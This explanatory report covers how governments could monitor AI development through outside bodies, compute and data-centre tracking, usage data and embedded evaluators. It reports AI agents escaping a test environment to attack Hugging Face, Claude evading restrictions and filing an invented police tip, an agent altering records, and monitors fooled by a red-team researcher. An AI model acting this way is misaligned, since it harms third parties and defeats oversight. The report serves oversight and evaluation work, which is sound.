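# Third-party monitoring of AI development for governments: who would monitor, and with what access

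## Why a government would use outsiders to watch AI development

In third-party monitoring of AI development, an outside body gathers information about how companies build and use artificial intelligence, checks it, and reports to a government. This body, called the monitor, is separate from both the company it examines and the government department that reads its report. Other industries have long had similar arrangements, such as outside accountants checking a firm's books and independent laboratories testing consumer products. In AI the practice is new and rests mostly on contracts that companies sign voluntarily, though some legislatures have begun to write it into law.

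Governments are interested in monitoring AI development because they have little first-hand knowledge of it. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, describes "a major knowledge gap" between companies and governments about the technology and its risks. A ministry deciding whether to regulate AI, buy it or prepare for attacks that use it depends on information held by a handful of firms.

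Third-party monitoring involves a government that wants information, a developer (a company or other organisation that trains AI models) that holds it, and a monitor that collects and checks it. Each has reason to be wary. The developer has legitimate reasons to withhold some information, since a description of a security weakness helps thieves as well as inspectors, but it also has a commercial interest in looking safe. The monitor needs the developer's cooperation but must be willing to report findings that embarrass it. The government turned to outsiders because it had too few experts, and it may also have too few to tell a good report from a poor one.

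### What the developer knows at each stage

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Several laws define the term by the computing power used in training. In training, the developer runs large amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a program adjusts them until the model predicts the data well. Further rounds of training, in which the model attempts tasks and is scored, shape how it behaves. Over these months, the developer knows how much computing power it is using, what data it is training on and how fast the model is improving. It can also see odd behaviour in the model if someone looks for it. A government can count data centres and chip sales, but it cannot see what the chips are running.

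Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers run some evaluations with the safeguards off. OpenAI, for example, measures hacking ability with a test named ExploitGym, leaving out the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products so that it can see the model's full ability. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that such tests inform decisions about whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. It also acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that the model scored better on tests somebody built. An official therefore learns little from the score without seeing the test.

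The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses a model inside the company, often before release and sometimes without ever releasing it. Staff may have the model write code or run experiments for months without anyone outside the company knowing it exists, and the developer keeps the logs. After release, anyone can try the model, so outside scrutiny tends to begin then, but still only the developer can see what people ask for and how often the safeguards fail.

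### What there is to watch, and how

A monitor can watch the whole field, one company or one model. Watching the field means following publications, computing power and use across many developers and countries. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark urged governments to do this kind of work. A monitor can do much of it without anyone's permission. Watching a company means looking at its staff, security, decisions and internal deployments, and watching a model means testing it.

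The methods also differ. An evaluation tests a model at a single point in time. An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard; it may include evaluations, but it also covers records, staff and procedures. Monitoring continues over time. If a model could find flaws in software, an evaluation would reveal that ability. An audit would establish whether the company ran the evaluation when its own rules required it, and what managers did with the result. Monitoring would detect when the company developed a new version of the model or managers quietly changed the rules.

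*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for outside scrutiny. It recommends that auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information and examine the whole company, because risk arises from the way software, hardware and management interact, and harm can occur even when no outside customer uses the model. The paper calls judging the whole from one part in isolation an "abstraction error". It also warns that an audit's conclusion may mislead within days or weeks, because models, surrounding software and users' habits change. It therefore proposes attaching conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when the conditions no longer hold, and combining periodic deep reviews with automated checks in between.

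### Two incidents of 2026

In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were working as agents, each using software tools to pursue a task through many steps without a person directing it. The task was ExploitGym, and the agents went looking for the answers. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, around 1,200 of them found an improvised message board where they could cooperate, and 700 joined the attack.

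OpenAI's technical report on the affair, from late August, shows fairly exactly who knew what. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. Responders to a second alert, on 5 July, discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software library. They shut that installation down and closed the known gaps, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the message board meant, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the open internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

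Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security team stopped it, and on 16 July the company told users in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not yet know who the intruder was. Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's staff realized that their own agent was responsible only after a further internal alert on 19 July. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI by then, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent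 going rogue* (2026).

Little in this chronology suggests that OpenAI concealed anything. For most of the period its leaders did not know what was happening, and an official who telephoned them on 17 July would have got a sincere but wrong answer. A monitor that only collected the company's statements would have added nothing. A monitor with a right to see security alerts would have had two chances to catch the problem before the break-in, though nobody can say whether its staff would have judged the June alert better than the people on call did. The model that did most of the damage was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so checks that begin at release would have missed it.

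OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records it already had. PBS reported that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had hacked into other organisations.

A later disclosure by Anthropic involved milder behaviour than the attack on Hugging Face, but a longer delay. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes how Anthropic's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and said it had briefed the White House and notified every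 agency.

The sensitive form was the Philadelphia police's tip page for unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude invented a witness's recollection and sent it on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", had not noticed the tip because it had gone to spam. A public authority therefore had the evidence on its own system for eleven weeks but had no means of recognising it.

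### The alternatives to outsiders

In both cases the public learned the cause from the developer, which is a reason to rely on developers' own reports. The people who trained a model know it best, and self-reporting costs a government almost nothing. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly even though, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes, it fell outside California's disclosure rules.

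The authorities learned of the Hugging Face attack because the victim called the police and the company chose to disclose it. The law may not have required a report. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, but an official of that office said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law and AI finds it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered any of the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois.

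Self-reports also lack a common standard. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, their written rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks, but staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee point out that the law sets no standard for the contents. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of such risk from internal use of their models, but SB 53 exempts both these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from testing what the state receives.

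Whistleblowers report what a company would rather leave out, and SB 53 protects them. They have the most important kind of independence, and they understand what they see. But an employee has to recognise that something is wrong before reporting it, and in June OpenAI's responders looked at the warning and let the test continue. A government also cannot base its plans on whistleblowers, because it cannot send them a list of questions.

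The main alternative to outside monitoring is a public body with its own expert staff. A legislature can give such a body the right to demand documents and enter premises, which no private group has by itself. The body can handle classified material, does not need to take fees from the firms it inspects, and answers indirectly to voters. Supporters of this approach also worry that a state that gets all its knowledge of AI from outsiders may lose the ability to judge that knowledge. Some public expertise already exists. According to the broadcaster KRDO, a public institute disclosed in August 2026 that an agent in one of its own tests had tried to persuade real people to run malicious code, and had altered earlier records after a challenge. Anthropic replied that the test conditions were "deliberately permissive". On the same day, leading AI companies were at the White House discussing a plan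 for the government to review the most advanced models before release.

Brundage and colleagues, however, doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and agility for the work. Several of them belong to organisations that test AI models, so they have a stake in the question, but the doubt is reasonable when developers want to hire the same few specialists. Public inspectors are also subject to political pressure. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), Trump administration officials told the main federal testing body in June to stop publishing assessments, after it had released more than 40, while a classified process took over. Companies still submit their models and federal officials still see the results, but state authorities, legislators and foreign governments lose a shared baseline.

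Outsiders can in principle combine a public inspector's independence with specialist skill, and they can start work sooner than a civil service can recruit. They can also receive confidential information that a company will not publish. Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weak points in their systems. A monitor bound to secrecy could have received the names and checked the account. But outsiders lack legal power, so without a statute they see only what the developer agrees to show. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can now heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on private information. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models, but only after the July attack and in cooperation with OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026).

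An outsider with no access is even weaker. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, based on the safety report the company had published for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the group could not inspect the company to find out who was right.

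## Tracking research, computing power and use without entering the companies

A government can learn a good deal about AI without developers' consent, because companies publish papers, buy chips, put up large buildings and sell products. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) set out an early plan for collecting such evidence systematically. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic. They observed that governments use inflation figures to steer economies but had nothing comparable for AI and relied on occasional meetings of experts.

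Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI products already on sale and to follow research for signs of what would come next. The testing had a precedent in 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups. The two proposed doing such testing continuously, since companies keep updating their systems. To follow research, they suggested counting papers by topic and country, recording scores on standard tests and estimating the computing power behind large projects. They expressly did not ask for company secrets, and would have given governments the same access as an ordinary customer.

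Under this plan, governments would choose the questions and keep the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, search tools and indexes) in-house. They would use subcontracts or grants for work that needs specialist skill, such as reading new papers on image generation to judge how far the technique has advanced. Keeping the core in government would tie the work to policy decisions, train civil servants and make the state less dependent on suppliers. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that the plan could fail if the measurement office produced figures no policymaker needs. They therefore advised starting with small pilot projects, each for a specific policy problem, such as tracking which economically important tasks companies are handing to AI.

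The 2021 paper contains no budget. Its cheapest option gives existing teams extra projects, and its most ambitious creates a new department. Later proposals give some idea of the scale. Anthropic, citing the paper, recommended raising NIST's funding for AI work by $15 million over its 2023 level. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the cost of continuously monitoring the AI landscape and testing models at $13.7 million a year, enough for some 39 specialists at its rate of about $350,000 each. That sum includes the testing, so tracking from public sources alone would cost less. The $13.7 million is part of an $84 million plan for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body inside NIST. CAISI now has about $15 million.

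Since 2021, governments have mostly built testing institutes. In 2023 Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with a reported £100 million (Clark, 2023, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*), which grew into today's AI Security Institute. The United States founded the forerunner of CAISI the same year. Universities, non-profits and firms that sell their data do most of the continuous tracking that Whittlestone and Clark wanted inside government. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a British study of the existing trackers, found that some had stopped and others relied on volunteers or small organisations that might not last. Three years later, the Institute for Progress judged that an expert team in the US government to follow AI progress still "largely doesn't exist".

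### Papers, patents and benchmarks

The best-known count of publications and patents is the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China leads in papers, citations and patents granted, while the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 to China's 30. The web version of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35. The totals depend on a judgment about which models are notable, and they differ by almost a fifth between the two versions. The ratio between the countries barely changes, so the figures are better for comparing countries than for counting models.

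Such counts also arrive late. The 2026 report's figures for the hundred most-cited papers stop at 2024. More seriously, the method depends on companies publishing what they do. Whittlestone and Clark could assume in 2021 that the AI sector routinely produced data about itself, but Stanford HAI now finds that OpenAI, Google and Clark's own company, Anthropic, no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. A fall in published work on a topic may mean that researchers have lost interest in it, or that it has become valuable enough to keep secret.

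Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a score, measure ability more directly. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, combines many of them into a single capabilities index and publishes a margin of error for each model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes two models released in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scores 150.25 (range 148.79 to 152.00), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.93 (range 146.57 to 152.57). Because the ranges overlap, an official could safely conclude that the two companies were level at the time, but not that either was ahead.

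The margins cover only statistical error. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the test questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case the model will do worse on new ones, and that scores don't measure how a model affects people when a business uses it. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between good models once several of them get nearly everything right. The co-chairs of Stanford HAI's index add that independent testing does not always confirm the results developers report, which is a reason for a government to rerun important tests itself, as it can for any model on public sale.

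### Chips and data centres

Training and running large models takes buildings full of specialised chips, which give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how staff use these pictures to estimate the number of chips at a site. They find the site through news reports, company announcements or earlier research, and look for rows of fans, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They then count the cooling units and measure the fans. Using a statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that the electrical power of the computers inside. They divide this figure by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips.

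At a Google building in Omaha, for instance, Epoch AI's staff saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. That almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit document. But six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts for each building of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the staff mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method does not yet work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

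Epoch AI reckons that an estimate of a site's computing power supply falls within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It is much less certain how much of the world's AI computing capacity its database covers. On 3 December 2026 it put the share at 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. Many smaller sites escape notice, and local authorities differ in which permits they publish.

Rival trackers also disagree. The newsletter Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. The two may be measuring different things, but outsiders cannot easily check, because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. Whittlestone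 and Clark had predicted that if governments did not measure AI, private interests would do it for their own purposes.

Satellites can also observe sites abroad, which helps a government that has no legal power over foreign developers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists its November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China. Monitors can also track hardware through sales figures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. They reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a common unit.

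Finding out who uses the chips is harder, because AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud firms, often under secret contracts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, but the estimate starts from OpenAI's own reports of its electricity capacity. A government could do better than any private tracker. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests combining import duties, export-control records and financial filings with Epoch AI's data, and requiring cloud providers to collect documents from customers who want to train large models.

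### Estimating the size of a training run

Several laws use the computing power spent on training to decide which models they cover, so an outsider's estimate of it can indicate whether a model is covered. The estimate is simple to calculate when a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every parameter, or weight, is used in one multiplication and one addition, two operations in total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains.

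Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta released to the public, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a little over a third of the 10²⁶ operations at which some laws begin to apply, so small errors in the inputs would not put it over that threshold.

If the developer publishes details of its hardware instead, an outsider can estimate the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and each chip's top speed. Training runs reach only 30% to 50% of that speed, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips, so the outsider has to assume a percentage. The estimate is still usually accurate to within a factor of three.

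For a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, neither method works unless the company discloses the numbers or they leak. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute it knows, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the closed model's scores. Its researchers tested this by hiding the true figure for one known model at a time and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B they got 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about two thirds of the real amount. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B they got 1.5 × 10²⁵, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. The second error would matter legally because it puts the model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act.

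For Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic released in 2025, Epoch AI gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, marked "speculative", with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The threshold of 10²⁶ lies inside that range, so nobody outside the company could have established whether the model was above it. In the same list, from mid-2025, Epoch AI included 33 models that it believed were above 10²⁵ operations and referred to 22 more that it thought were below that level but could not rule out.

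Newer training methods have weakened even this kind of guess. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that, until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more computing power on the first stage of training, text prediction, than on everything after it. They then found ways to get more out of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model's attempts at tasks are scored, and could match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the computing power in the first stage. A high score therefore no longer implies a large first stage, and GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which rely on these methods.

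The formula fails for a related reason. It counts the tokens a model learns from, but in reinforcement learning the model also generates many attempts, and each token it generates takes about two operations per parameter even if the developer discards the attempt. Only the developer knows how many attempts there were. Knowing the hardware would still leave a wide range of estimates, since Epoch AI assumes that chips run at anywhere between 5% and 20% of their top speed during reinforcement learning, a fourfold difference even before other uncertainties are included. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include the computation used to train a large model that wrote its training data.

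Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, an estimate that is off by a factor of 2.2 is off by about six months of progress. That is accurate enough for planning a budget or judging a rival country's position, but not for deciding whether a particular company must file a report, so laws that rely on thresholds need developers to declare their training compute.

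### Prices, hiring and business surveys

Outsiders can also estimate what a company is doing from its spending and hiring. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. The upper end is nine times the lower, partly because "a few tens" is vague and partly because nobody outside the company knows what it pays for chips. Epoch AI (2025) also keeps a database of AI companies' revenue, funding, staff numbers, users and spending on computing. The AI Index has used hiring data from LinkedIn and the labour-market firm Emsi Burning Glass. Such data can show that a company is expanding or moving into a new field, often before it announces a product. But a job advertisement may not lead to a hire, and staff working on a secret project have good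 reason to describe their jobs vaguely.

Statistical offices are better placed to learn how the rest of the economy uses AI, because businesses are used to answering their questions. The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI in a regular survey. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) treats the survey as an example of how to find out which sectors depend on the technology. Britain's Office for National Statistics can compel businesses to supply specific data under a 2017 law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers international information on AI strategies, skills and investment.

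A survey covers firms that the other public sources miss because they would never appear in the news. But the person filling in the form may not know that the company's accounting software contains a language model, or that half the staff use a chatbot on their own phones, which would make the survey underestimate AI use. A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with AI from a bank that uses it to assess loans.

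### Incidents and published usage data

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm from AI systems. Members of the public send in cases, mostly from the news, and editors decide which to accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute values it as a record of past mistakes but expects it to lean towards spectacular failures and to miss small, common ones. The number of entries can also rise simply because journalists have become more interested in AI. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police could not have entered such a database until Anthropic disclosed it.

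The Institute proposed that Britain build a national version that would add incidents known to regulators but not to the public. It cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 96% agreed that leading developers should report accidents and near misses to the state.

Developers could fill many of the gaps by publishing information about how people use their products, but they release little of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 for openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be because the 2025 edition added new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and what happens after release. Stanford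 CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page adds that American companies score higher on average than foreign ones, mainly because they disclose more about use. Differences between countries in published usage figures would therefore partly reflect how much their developers disclose.

Some researchers have tried to get round this secrecy with estimates of web traffic, and others with chat logs they collected from volunteers. Neither source covers business customers who reach a model through their own software.

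### What governments could ask of hosts and application providers

Once a model is on sale, companies other than its developer often have information about it. A host runs the model on its servers, as Microsoft does for the French developer Mistral, and an application provider builds a product on top of it, as the language-learning company Duolingo did with GPT-4. A government can question either without going through the developer. The following items come from a list Stein and colleagues compiled of data worth asking for.

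| Whom to ask | Data | What it would reveal | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Number of users and total volume of use | How quickly AI is spreading | Coarse; a survey may do as well |
| Hosts | Use by industry and region | Critical sectors that depend on a few models | Shows competitors where the market is open |
| Hosts | Minutes of downtime per month | Harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already rewards reliability |
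| Application providers | Purpose of requests, such as screening CVs | Which uses regulators should look at first | Commercially sensitive |
| Application providers | How often the AI uses tools such as a web browser | How far it can act on its own | May expose details of the product |
| Application providers | Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; volunteers may not be typical |
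| Either | Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse | Gives firms a reason to detect less, and helps attackers |

Much of the value would come from combining these figures. Fifty complaints about AI recruitment software suggest a much more common problem if it screened a thousand applicants than if it screened ten million, and only usage data can show how many it screened. Usage data could also show whether many employers rely on the same few systems, in which case a bias in one could shut the same people out of many jobs. Stein and colleagues call combining data in this way "interconnected" monitoring, and compare it with how the US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' observations of individual patients to a drug's effects across the population.

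Privacy is the main limit on what a government should collect. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' business, and application providers expect hosts not to read their customers' messages. However, most items on the list are totals that identify nobody, and only the chat logs contain personal material. Developers already scan conversations for misuse, largely with automated tools. For the logs, Stein and colleagues recommend getting consent, removing identities and giving access to as few employees as possible. Asking for consent makes the logs less useful for research, because people who know that an official may read a conversation will leave out what researchers most want to study. A government that starts with totals by industry would avoid most of these problems and still know far more than it does now.

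A government would also have to decide whether to request information or require it. Voluntary requests are quick and flexible, but the companies with the best records are the most likely to answer. Compulsory reporting covers every company but usually needs legislation, and officials must already understand the field well enough to know what to request. Funding for any outside analysts is a further problem, because industry-funded studies can be of poor quality.

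Two gaps would remain even with legal powers. The first is that OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT itself, so the most widely used product has no separate host for a government to ask. The second is that anyone with suitable hardware can run models with published weights, and a government cannot send a questionnaire to the owners of thousands of private machines if it does not know who they are.

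### Unreleased models and internal use

The sources described so far depend on what a company has published, bought, built or sold. A model its developer keeps to itself has no public benchmark score, no customers and usually no paper. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a model, and no outside tracker could have listed it beforehand. Epoch AI warns that its projections of how many models will pass a given size are likely to undercount them, partly because developers may not publicly document some models.

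Data centres are visible from outside but reveal little about how companies use their computing power. According to Epoch AI, a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI had more than that at the end of 2025, and used it both for research and to serve around a billion people. Even an analyst who knew the exact number of chips could not tell how the company divided them between serving customers, running experiments and training a new model, and the building would look the same from above however they were divided.

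Internal deployment is hidden in the same way, and specialists worry particularly about developers using their own models to automate research. If the models take over much of that work, progress could speed up sharply inside the company, and outsiders would notice only when the next product came out. The Institute for Progress has therefore asked AI companies to publish information on how far they have automated their own research, and has asked Congress to require them to be open about how they manage the risks.

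*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that without better information a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It calls for compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. Outside tracking could help check the hardware reports. Satellite estimates can be off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, so they would probably expose a company that declared only half the computing power at a known site, but not one that left out a tenth. They would not help check reports on the capabilities of a model that nobody outside the company had used.

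## Who could do the monitoring

Epoch AI's analysts can count the cooling fans at Google's data centre in Omaha without Google's permission. But testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent, which only a few organisations had obtained by late 2026. Most of these are small research groups. The other candidates to do the monitoring are consultancies and audit firms, universities, national laboratories, start-ups and governments' own testing institutes.

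Even groups that work entirely from outside AI companies may depend on the industry they study. Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with Britain's technology ministry and with large AI companies such as Google, and it built a mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI.

### METR

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. It began as a team within another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's list of updates.

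METR has never taken money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it examines. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund it, and the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, pays it for technical advice.

For METR's broadest project so far, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought" (the working a model writes out before it answers), and private information about how they used the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the project found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge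 or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A government could use this kind of finding because the same people put the same questions to four competitors. METR also tests individual models before release, including GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, and it checks developers' safeguards from inside. In early 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, so doing the same would be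 much harder for a model that has to plan in writing. Later that year a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did a similar exercise at OpenAI and found further weaknesses.

METR has also disagreed publicly with a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The dispute matters because a developer's safety framework depends on somebody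 noticing when a model crosses such a threshold.

The terms of METR's work at Anthropic changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access" and would publish its results. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's opinion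 was better founded because of its deeper access, but readers were less able to check it.

METR's small size is a weakness in guarding secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it counts both incidents as near-misses and now spends more on security. Its confidentiality policy has six levels, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing (METR, 2026). This private policy does not entitle METR to hold a government's classified material.

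### Apollo Research, Transluce and other specialists

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work with the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. "Embedded" assessors work inside a developer and use some of its internal resources, instead of testing a finished model from their own offices.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model appears to follow its developer's wishes while working against them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether training rewards a model for undermining the controls on it, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo has worked with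 OpenAI before, including on training meant to prevent scheming.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave the team unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo also offers its own monitoring software, Watcher, so it could end up selling to companies whose monitoring it assesses.

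Transluce is a non-profit laboratory led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Its staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. The work will last six weeks from early December, and OpenAI will provide computing power and desks but no fee. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will send an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. This limit on publication removes much of the benefit for a government, which has no other way to learn about unreleased models.

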